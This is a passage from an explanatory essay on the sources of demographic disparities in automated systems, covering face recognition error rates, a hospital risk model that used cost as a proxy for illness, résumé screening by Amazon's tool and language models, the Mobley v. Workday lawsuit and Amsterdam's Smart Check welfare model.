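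Even very low false match rates matter when a system searches a large database. NIST gives the example of an algorithm that searches a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. It falsely matches one pair of women in 100,000 and one pair of men in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. For a woman who isn't in the database, the expected number of false matches is 20,000/100,000, or 0.2. For a man, it is 80,000/10,000,000, or 0.008. Searching for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the database would therefore produce about 200 false matches for the women and 8 for the men, although women make up only a fifth of the database. If the database is a watchlist at a football stadium, guards may stop innocent spectators because of these false matches.

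### NIST's measurements

The largest public test remains NIST's 2019 study. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, which the US government collected from visa applicants, applicants for immigration benefits, travellers at the border and people under arrest. False positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by factors below 3.

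In the high-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among people from eastern Europe. In American police photographs, false positive rates were highest among American Indians. Women had more false positives than men in every dataset, but sex had a smaller effect than race. Children and the elderly had more false positives than middle-aged adults.

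False negatives depended more on the photographs. In police photographs, which follow a standard set-up, the algorithms missed Asian and American Indian people more often than Black or white people. In the lower-quality photographs from border crossings, the algorithms generally missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often. A group's false negative rate therefore reflects the camera and lighting as well as the algorithm.

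In 2022 NIST published ways to summarise such results in a single number. One is the *maximum over the geometric mean*, which compares the worst group's error rate with a typical one:

max(FMR₁, …, FMRₙ) / (FMR₁ × … × FMRₙ)^(1/n)

Here FMR₁ to FMRₙ are the false match rates of the n groups. If four groups have false match rates of 1, 1, 10 and 100 per million, their geometric mean is 5.6 per million and the measure is about 18. Another measure is the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when every group has the same error rate and approaches 1 as errors become concentrated in one group. An international standard has required both since 2024. Neither would change if a better algorithm cut every group's error rate by 99%, because they measure relative inequality, not how many errors people suffer.

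Large differences persist in more recent tests. In an example that NIST published in 2025, an algorithm from the company Innovatrics had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The threshold was the same for all three groups, and the photographs were well-controlled portraits. The size of the gap also varies between algorithms. NIST estimated that the false match rate was about 60 times as high for West African women as for East European women with one algorithm, and about 4 times as high with another.

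In *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, Singal (2026) reported that by August 2026 the leading algorithms had nearly equal scores on the older benchmarks for comparing two photographs, and developers were competing on demographic performance and difficult images instead. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) found that demographic disparities remained in NIST's September results, so better average accuracy has evidently not removed them.

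### Groups missing from the training data

NIST's tests contain one strong hint that training data matter. Most algorithms had high false positive rates on East Asian faces, but several developed in China had low ones, probably because their developers had more East Asian photographs to train on. The comparison is only suggestive, because NIST tested finished products without studying how the companies had trained them, and it states in its report that it did not analyze cause and effect. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* nevertheless names under-representation in the training data as a possible cause of unequal false match rates.

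Controlled experiments support the suspicion. Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, trained one type of network on 16 datasets. Most were subsets of BUPT-Balancedface, a collection of web photographs with 7,000 people in each of four groups that its creators labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They tested every network on pairs of photographs from another collection, Racial Faces in the Wild. Half the pairs showed the same person. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the network classified correctly.

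| Training data | African | Asian | White | Indian | All pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 94.85 | 94.37 | 96.97 | 95.48 | 95.13 |
| No African faces | 83.05 | 93.30 | 96.03 | 94.23 | 86.56 |
| No Asian faces | 93.75 | 85.60 | 96.32 | 94.45 | 90.39 |
| No white faces | 93.57 | 93.92 | 92.08 | 94.72 | 92.88 |
| No Indian faces | 94.23 | 94.65 | 96.55 | 92.05 | 93.42 |

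Leaving a group out of the training data reduced accuracy for that group by 3 to 12 points, while no other group lost more than 1.3. The smaller dataset therefore explains little of the loss. Kolla and Savadamuthu also found that, by the network's measure of similarity, African faces were the least similar to those of the other groups. This may be why accuracy on African faces fell the most when they were left out.

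The last column shows the effect of using a single threshold for all groups. Kolla and Savadamuthu chose the best threshold for each group when they tested it separately, and one common threshold when they tested all the pairs together. With all four groups in the training data, accuracy with the common threshold was only 0.3 points below the average of the four separate results. Without African faces, it was 5 points below. A network trained without a group therefore tells its members apart less well and also puts their scores on a different scale.

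When a group is absent from the training data but present in use, the distribution has shifted, and the first view fits well. Distribution shift can also arise after training, when the developer chooses the threshold. NIST notes that buyers often use the developer's recommended threshold, which the developer may have tested on a different mix of people. If the new users include a group with a higher false match rate, the system will make more false matches than the buyer expects. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the highest false match rate. This protects everyone against false matches, but more people in every group will fail to match their own photographs.

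### Equal numbers of men and women

If unequal numbers fully explained the disparity, equalising them should remove it. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes a 2020 test of this by Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer, using seven mixtures of men and women. They trained networks on all of a large web collection, on a version with enough men's photographs removed to equalise the numbers, and on five smaller sets with different shares of women. The smaller sets each had the same number of people and almost exactly the same number of images. The test photographs came from MORPH, a collection of police photographs with a plain grey background and controlled lighting.

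The results below are for the five smaller sets. They give the percentage of matching pairs that the network accepted at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Women's share of training data | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50 | 94.94 | 99.81 | 97.88 |
| 25% | 99.21 | 96.51 | 99.78 | 98.58 |
| 50% | 99.24 | 97.45 | 99.72 | 98.44 |
| 75% | 98.59 | 97.57 | 99.43 | 98.85 |
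| 100% | 90.91 | 97.71 | 94.79 | 98.35 |

When trained on equal numbers of men and women, the network still failed to match 2.55% of the image pairs of white women, compared with 0.76% for white men. Training it only on women barely improved the results for white women and made those for white men much worse. The training set that was 75% women gave the best results for Black women and the smallest gap between men and women in both racial groups, although men did slightly worse with it than with equal numbers.

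The table indicates that leaving a group out of the training data lowers accuracy for that group, as in the experiments on race. Once each sex makes up at least a quarter of the data, changing the proportions further has much less effect, and no mixture makes accuracy equal for men and women. Because the measure holds the false match rate constant, it can hide differences in false matches, which are the larger problem in NIST's tests.

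The two larger sets show a drawback of balancing by deletion. The full collection contained 59,563 men and 22,499 women. When the researchers removed 37,064 of the men, accuracy for white women fell from 99.39% to 99.09%, even though no photographs of women were removed. The network had apparently learned something from the men's faces that helped it tell women apart. The gap between white men and white women grew from 0.42 to 0.56 percentage points.

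That result depended on the training method. These figures come from the most accurate method, which requires each photograph to resemble others of the same person by a clear margin. With an older method that has no such margin, and a smaller collection of photographs, deleting the extra men raised accuracy for white women from 76.70% to 83.71% and for white men from 89.23% to 90.10%. The same deletion therefore helped women under one method and slightly hurt them under the other. This supports the second view's claim that data and algorithm together produce a disparity.

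### Equal numbers from each race

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tried 89 racial mixtures. Every training set contained 5,000 people from BUPT-Balancedface with 18 photographs each, and only the proportions changed. The researchers measured inequality by the variance of the four groups' accuracies. These are five of their results with ArcFace:

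| Training mixture | African | Asian | White | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.68 | 71.70 | 80.68 | 75.25 | 74.83 | 13.53 |
| 60% African, 13% from each other group | 75.97 | 72.05 | 80.73 | 75.82 | 76.14 | 9.49 |
| 50% African, 50% white | 76.38 | 72.90 | 83.68 | 77.10 | 77.52 | 15.20 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.52 | 70.15 | 72.05 | 70.43 | 71.04 | 0.60 |
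| 100% white | 66.48 | 73.05 | 84.15 | 76.92 | 75.15 | 40.91 |

Training on the balanced set gave accuracy 9 points higher for white faces than for African and Asian ones. The set with 60% African faces gave more equal results without lowering accuracy for any group. A mixture of African and Asian faces gave the most equal results, but only because accuracy for white and Indian faces fell to the level of the others, and it improved for no group. Training on a mixture of African and white faces gave higher accuracy for Asian and Indian faces than the balanced set did, even though the mixture contained neither group.

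Gwilliam and colleagues also compare the balanced set, which had a variance of 13.53, with one that is 30% African, which had a variance of only 8.24. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. They tried 22 mixtures very close to balance, with each group between 23% and 30%, and 21 of them had a lower variance than the balanced set. Their average variance was 11.4. Small moves away from balance in almost every direction are unlikely to reduce inequality, so the balanced network's variance was probably high partly by chance. The broader pattern is more convincing. Inequality generally fell as the share of African faces grew and rose as the share of white faces grew.

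The photographs may explain much of this. Asian and Indian faces tended to fill more of the image in the training data than in the test data, while African and white faces filled a similar share in both. So the training set had equal numbers from each group, but there was still a distribution shift for two of them. Kolla and Savadamuthu scored the quality of the same training photographs with an automatic tool and found that African faces had the highest average (71.6) and Asian faces the lowest (66.6). They think good photographs teach the network features that help it with every group, but they warn that the quality tool may be biased.

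The number of photographs per person also matters. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people from each group, with ten photographs each, then added 12,500 photographs from one group. Extra photographs of people already in the data nearly always raised accuracy more than photographs of new people. A network can therefore learn more about a group from one dataset than from another, even if the group's share is the same in both.

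Kolla and Savadamuthu provide the clearest test of whether the size of a training set matters more than its racial balance. They compared the balanced set with MS1MV3, which is about four times as large and whose faces are 76.3% white, 14.5% African, 6.6% Asian and 2.6% Indian.

| Error rate in Kolla and Savadamuthu's test | African | Asian | White | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 5.15% | 5.63% | 3.03% | 4.52% |
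| MS1MV3 | 3.25% | 3.58% | 0.98% | 2.68% |

Accuracy was higher for every group with the larger, unbalanced set, including Indian people, although that set had fewer than half as many Indian faces as the balanced one. Its fairness relative to the balanced set depends on the measure. The standard deviation of the four accuracies was almost the same, at 1.13 points for the balanced set and 1.16 for MS1MV3, because each error rate fell by about two points. But the ratio of the worst error rate to the best nearly doubled, from 1.9 to 3.7. Kolla and Savadamuthu warn that smaller absolute gaps don't make a model less biased. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research in which the company Fime and academic partners similarly concluded that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in these systems.

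In *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes*, Yucer, Tektas and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy was modestly more even across groups of faces with balanced training data. They grouped faces by 21 visible features, such as skin type, eyelid shape and hair colour, instead of by race. The standard deviation of accuracy across these features was 2.44 points for a network trained on unbalanced data and 2.06 for one trained on BUPT-Balancedface. But the networks also differed in depth and training method, so the change in data may not have caused the improvement.

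Kolla and Savadamuthu estimated that women make up only 1.6% of the African faces in Racial Faces in the Wild, compared with 26% to 32% of the faces in its other groups. All tests on this dataset therefore measure accuracy for African people almost entirely on men. Since women generally have higher error rates, the tests probably make the disparity look smaller than it is.

### Balanced data and representative data

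These experiments show that unequal numbers from each race are not the only cause of unequal face recognition. They don't directly test whether representative data produce a disparity, because equal numbers from each race are not representative of most populations. NIST's database for testing searches, which is meant to resemble real databases, has nearly nine times as many people in its largest group as in its smallest. The experiments also mix different kinds of photographs. The public collections contain mostly web photographs, many of celebrities, but the researchers tested some of the networks on police photographs.

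The experiments on sex come closer to testing representative training data. Women are about half of most populations, so a training set with equal numbers of men and women is nearly representative in that respect, yet a gap in accuracy between the sexes remained. The gap could still come partly from the difference between web photographs and police photographs, if that difference affects women more. To settle this, someone would need to train a network on a random sample of an agency's own photographs and test it on another random sample from the same agency.

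### Hair, skin and the shape of the face

Some of the gap comes from the test images, not from training. In a 2021 study that *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* also covers, Albiero and colleagues measured how much of each test image showed the face. In the police photographs, the face filled 25% to 45% of most images of women and 45% to 70% of most images of men. Long hair often covered women's ears and the sides of their faces, and women's faces were also smaller on average, so the network had less facial detail to use.

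To make the visible face area equal for women and men, the researchers then blacked out the parts of every image where fewer than 10% of the women's photographs showed the face. They paired each woman's image with the man's image whose visible face area overlapped most with hers. They did not retrain the network, which had learned from a collection with too few women. The gap in false non-matches disappeared for Black and white people, and women did slightly better than men in some comparisons. In a set of Asian celebrity photographs, the gap narrowed but remained.

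The third view has good support for false non-matches, because the photographs contained less information about women. An airport could reduce the problem by asking travellers to tie back their hair. NIST gives similar examples, such as poor lighting that leaves dark skin underexposed and cameras that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people. Such unequal errors need not be a fault in the recognition model, but they may still be a fault in the system as a whole.

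Hair can also change which group appears to do worse. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, trained networks on 5,000 men, each with the same number of photographs, and varied how many of the photographs showed a beard or moustache. They also included 5,000 women, whose photographs stayed the same throughout. They measured how well the network separated matching pairs from non-matching ones by

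d′ = (mean score of matching pairs − mean score of non-matching pairs) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. A higher d′ means better separation. These are the results when half of each man's training photographs showed facial hair:

| Test photographs | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean-shaven | 5.18 | 5.34 |
| One with facial hair, one without | 5.36 | 5.00 |
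| Both with facial hair | 6.00 | 5.65 |

Recognition worked better for White men when both photographs showed clean-shaven faces, and better for Black men otherwise. A tester could reach opposite conclusions about race by choosing photographs with more or fewer beards. Neither balancing the training data nor using more of it removed the differences between facial hairstyles. A network trained on 12 million images separated every kind of pair better than one trained on 120,000, but the gaps between kinds were wider.

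Direct evidence that skin tone causes racial differences in false matches is weak, although it is the most familiar explanation. Krishnapriya and colleagues tested it only among the Black men in the police photographs. They compared pairs of strangers whose scores were high enough to risk a false match with pairs with mid-range scores. If dark skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs should have contained more dark-skinned men. Three people rated each photograph on a six-step scale, and the two sets had nearly the same distribution of skin tones. A second experiment, with corrected colours, six raters and an automatic measure, had the same result. Almost none of the men were rated in the two lightest steps, so the experiments can't show what happens across the full range of skin tones.

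Face shape does not seem to explain the gap between men and women either. The Notre Dame team measured faces with a 3D scanner and compared men and women whose faces had similar proportions, but women's matching and non-matching scores were still closer together than men's. Comparing men and women with similar variation in face height made no visible difference, and wider faces did no better than narrower ones.

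The gap in false matches therefore still has no full explanation. Equalising the visible area of the face did not remove it. Albiero and colleagues found that photographs of different women formed clusters sooner than photographs of different men, and *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* takes this to mean that women's faces are inherently more similar. But the similarity measurements came from ArcFace, which was trained on a collection with far more men than women. They can't show whether women's faces are more alike or the network learned too little about how women differ. Networks trained on equal numbers of men and women also gave higher similarity scores to pairs of different women than to pairs of different men, which counts against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out.

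NIST also attributes false matches mainly to similar anatomy. But anatomy can't be the only cause, because algorithms developed in China had less trouble with East Asian faces than the others did. The similarity a network computes between two faces depends partly on which features its developers trained it to detect. NIST gives two reasons for unequal false match rates: developers don't train on diverse data, and they don't train their algorithms to equalise the rates. More varied photographs would address the first, but the second would remain even if the training data matched the population exactly.

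## Where disparities come from in screening patients, job applicants and benefit claimants

Testers of a face recognition system can check whether two photographs show the same person, but testers of screening systems rarely have such a clear answer to compare with. Hospitals don't record how much each patient would benefit from extra care, and employers never learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Developers train these systems on what organisations do record, such as bills, hiring decisions and the judgements of earlier staff. A disparity can therefore come from what was recorded as easily as from whose records were included.

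### Patients: cost in place of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from specially trained nurses. Places are expensive, so they use software to predict which patients will need the most care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these products. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

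The developer had trained the model on a national set of insurance claims. It predicted a patient's total medical costs in the next year from their age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, treatments, medications and costs in one year, but not their race. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the model's scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

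As a forecast of costs, the model worked about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The researchers then compared the same scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. If R is the score, C the cost, H the number of chronic conditions and E an average, then

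E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

Both can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work, child care and distrust of doctors may still keep people from treatment, and that some doctors may treat Black patients differently. Cost was therefore a proxy label that understated illness in Black patients, and even a perfect forecast of it would have given a sick Black patient the same score as a healthier White one.

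Black patients qualified automatically more often than White patients, but less often than their health warranted. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients qualified. Black patients qualified more often because they were sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2. A reviewer who compared only selection rates might have wrongly concluded that the model favoured Black patients.

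To test the explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's own records, using the same inputs and method but different labels. They trained each model on a random two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share who were Black |
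|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones, by about four percentage points each.

A larger and better-known pair of figures from the study, 17.7% and 46.5%, comes from a simulation rather than a new model. The researchers replaced White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation uses patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict, and it never replaces Black patients with White ones. The result measures the size of the disparity and shouldn't be read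 as predicting what retraining would achieve.

### Why a check for distribution shift would have missed it

Suppose the hospital had compared the developer's training records with its own current records. It could have checked the share of Black patients, how common each diagnosis was and what patients with each diagnosis cost. If hospitals spent less on equally ill Black patients in both sets of records, nothing would have stood out. Adding a measure of health to the comparison would not have helped either, because the distributions could still match exactly:

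P_train(X, C, H, A) = P_use(X, C, H, A)

The fault was in the relation between C and H, which was the same on both sides, so comparing the two sides would not have revealed it.

The retrained models provide direct evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues divided one population at random, so the training and test patients differed only by chance, yet the model that predicted cost still selected far fewer Black patients than the model that predicted illness. The developer found a similar disparity when it repeated the analysis on its national data, which covered almost 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The developer then kept the sample, inputs and training process the same but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

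As in the factory example, testing each group separately would not have revealed the fault if the tests had used the recorded label as the right answer. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a second measure of what the programme was for.

The count of chronic conditions may also understate Black patients' needs. Patients who seldom see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed, and Black patients had slightly fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9). The real gap could therefore be wider than the measured one. A more basic objection is that hospitals also run these programmes to save money, so cost might itself be the goal. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, but they point out that the programmes don't lower costs overall and mainly prevent medical crises. Avoidable costs would fit that purpose better, and the model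 trained to predict them selected about 50% more Black patients than the one trained on total costs.

Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score.

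### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon's recruiting experiment is often cited as a lesson about training data with too few women. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and places, using ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, mostly by men. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms and rated candidates from one to five stars.

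By 2015, Amazon had found that its models' ratings for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon removed the effect of the terms it had found but couldn't be sure that other terms would not have a similar effect. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations.

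The explanation for the penalty depends on what outcome the models were trained to predict, which Dastin doesn't report. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied for a job, and 20 of the women mentioned a women's club or college. If the company hired 10% of both the men and the women, it probably hired about two of those 20, so the word "women's" wouldn't help predict who was hired, even though 90% of the résumés came from men. If the company hired 10% of the men but only 5% of the women, the word would predict rejection. So if the models were trained to predict hiring, past decisions that disadvantaged women could explain the penalty, but the shortage of women alone could not.

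If the developers instead trained the models to find people who resembled past applicants, any term that was rare among those applicants could count against a candidate, and the male majority alone would produce the penalty. Chance may also have contributed. With 500 models and 50,000 terms, some terms must have received strange weights, and Dastin's sources said that the tool often recommended unqualified people, almost at random. But chance should have helped women about as often as it hurt them.

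Distribution shift could also have occurred. The team wanted software that would search the web for people worth recruiting, and such people may differ from those who send Amazon a résumé. Nothing in the account links this difference to the lower ratings for women. Among people who did send résumés, a mostly male training set could have matched a mostly male pool quite well.

### Language models and swapped names

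Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to judge résumés, without training a model on their own applicants. Researchers test these models with a method that economists developed for human recruiters. They change only the name on a résumé to suggest a different race or sex and compare the results, so differences in qualifications can't explain any gap in the results.

In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan applied this approach to screening by retrieval, in which a model ranks résumés by how closely they match a job description. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring, cites their work as evidence of racial and gender disparities. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) concludes from it that these systems reproduce many of the disparities found in older hiring software. In 2025, An and colleagues reported a more mixed pattern from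 a large experiment with several models. Among candidates with comparable qualifications, those with names associated with women received higher scores, and those with names associated with Black men received lower ones.

In the broadest of the newer comparisons, the direction has changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 paired postings each. The oldest, GPT-3.5, said yes to White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black names. Models released from 2024 onwards showed no gap or favoured Black names. For thirteen models, the researchers also measured the gap between men and women:

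gap = [P(yes | male name) − P(yes | female name)] × 100

| Model | Gap in percentage points (a positive number favours men) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.11 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −5.80 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured men. It accepted the man and rejected the woman in 1,750 pairs, and did the opposite in 827. Even here, about a third of the answers that changed with the name favoured the woman. The gaps for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash were too small to distinguish from zero.

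The models that leaned further towards Black names also tended to lean further towards women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests that both tendencies come from the later stage of training, when developers teach a model that has already learned from web text to answer helpfully and avoid offensive stereotypes. That would fit the view that design choices contribute to disparities. But newer models also differ from older ones in their architecture and the text they learn from, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences from those of the later training.

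The direction of a disparity can also depend on whether a model is used to choose candidates or to set their salaries. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models identical résumés with male and female names and asked about qualifications, hiring and pay. The models rated women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended lower pay for them. Some suggested paying women about 89 cents for every dollar paid to men.

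Comparing two names also doesn't show which one changed the result. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore added a version of each résumé with no name. One Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, whether the name was male or female, and whether it was Black, Hispanic or White. One Claude model rated a well-qualified candidate for a human resources job higher with either a male or a female name than with no name. A DeepSeek model rated the same résumé higher only with female names. A test that only compared men with women would have missed the first two effects, because they moved both groups' ratings in the same direction.

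Small changes in a test can affect its results as much as the names do. *Can AI Judge You?* warns that models' outputs vary with the wording and format of a request, and that models often choose a candidate because of the order in which candidates appear. It cites a 2026 audit by Vohra and Ravikiran across hiring, lending and medical triage, in which position preferences and ties were comparable in size to the demographic effects. It also describes conflicting results from India, where one study found that models shortlisted names from dominant castes more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and detected no significant effect of gender, caste or region. These conflicts make it unsafe to infer from one audit how a different model will treat applicants for a different job.

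### What representative data would mean for a language model

Amazon could compare the people in its training data with its job applicants, but several parts of that comparison are missing for a language model.

An employer's records contain one row for each applicant, with a résumé and an outcome. A language model learns to predict the next word in news stories, forum posts, computer code and other web text, which has no such rows and mostly isn't about job applicants. P_train(X, Y, A) and P_use(X, Y, A) therefore don't describe the same kind of thing. Even if the text mentioned female engineers in proportion to their share of the workforce, it would not be a sample of applicants.

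The population a model will be used on is also hard to define. A hospital in Ohio and a software company in Bangalore may use the same model, and a training set that matched one applicant pool would misrepresent the other. A developer could instead aim to include text about every group, but that goal doesn't determine how the text should describe them.

Tuning adds a further difficulty because developers use it to move the model away from patterns in its original data. If web text often pairs "engineer" with men, a developer may reward answers that don't. The tuning examples are meant to show desirable answers, so a set that faithfully reproduced the web's associations would defeat the purpose. Developers have to test the model's behaviour to find out whether the tuning worked, because matching its data to a population can't show this.

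Name-swap studies show that a name affects the answer but not where that effect comes from, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim that distribution shift causes bias. They also can't show whether using the name would have made predictions more accurate, because the candidates are invented and have no job performance to compare with the predictions.

### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are considering how to apply anti-discrimination law to screening software in a case that has not yet produced a finding that the software is biased. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the human resources software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he was rejected for all of the more than 100 jobs he applied for at companies using Workday's screening tools. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports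 his allegation that some rejections came within hours. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications, while employers decide whom to reject.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) summarises the complaint's two explanations for the alleged disparity. One is that Workday trains its algorithms only on an employer's existing staff, who don't represent the people applying. That would be a distribution shift, since the system would learn from employees and judge applicants. The other is that a tool can detect which protected groups an employer disfavours and recommend them less often. That would be a fault in the label, and it would remain even if the training data came from the applicants themselves. Workday disputes the claim about staff data. It told the court that the tool in question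 only connects employers to other companies' AI features, but gave no evidence for this at the hearing.

According to *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Dorrian, 2025), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of *disparate impact*, which concern practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. On 16 May 2025, she let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group. The applicants needed only plausible allegations at that stage, and the ruling only allowed others to be notified and to join. In the summer of 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she also kept claims under California law in the case and refused Workday an early appeal.

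*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that the age group in the case includes only people whose applications went through Workday's AI features. If an employer rejected people by its own criteria, the court regards the software as no more responsible for those rejections than a spreadsheet would be. A measured disparity could therefore come from a model, an employer's filters or both, and the court has put off deciding which.

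Answering this question will require data that the applicants have struggled to get. Strydom reports that the court treated Workday's own bias tests of one tool, Candidate Skills Match, as confidential legal advice. The court also found that Workday did not possess the employers' applicant data, although the data are stored on its servers.

The latest filings date from 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's request to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and its opposition to wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case don't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causes. The judge will hear both motions on 9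 March 2027.

Workday also argues that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not, where we might expect a difference if the software caused the rejections. These statements come from people who were turned down, and there are no younger applicants to compare them with. According to the plaintiffs, employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. Because rejection is the usual result for everyone, neither Mobley's hundred rejections nor the similarity Workday cites can establish how the tools treat older people compared with younger ones.

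### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam had the data that the court lacks, and tried hard to avoid bias. It wanted a model called Smart Check to help select welfare applications for investigation, so that it could investigate fewer people and find more errors. An investigation doesn't mean that an application has failed, but officials can ask for bank statements and visit people's homes. Lighthouse Reports' 2025 *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on the city's code and tests that the city ran for the journalists.

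Amsterdam trained the model on past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The model used 15 pieces of information, none of which stated a person's sex or ethnicity. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. City staff had decided which past applications were worth investigating, and the city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective.

The city chose to equalise the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It reasoned that each group should carry an equal burden of needless investigations. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

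| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of the measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because its flags on them were more likely to be wrong. As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the groups' base rates differ. The figures imply that staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. If the model had found the same share of the applications worth investigating in both groups, and its flags had been equally reliable, the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants would have been 17.4% by Chouldechova's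 identity, which is almost exactly the actual figure.

Recorded base rates were therefore enough to produce the first disparity, without any difference between training and use. Someone who thinks unequal errors aren't necessarily a fault could defend the model on this ground. But as with arrests, the recorded base rates may themselves reflect bias, for example if officials were quicker to call a foreign applicant's mistake suspicious. Whether they do is unclear from the city's existing process. That process wrongly investigated women more often than men, and people with foreign nationality apparently less often than people with only Dutch nationality, so the model did not simply copy the process's pattern of errors.

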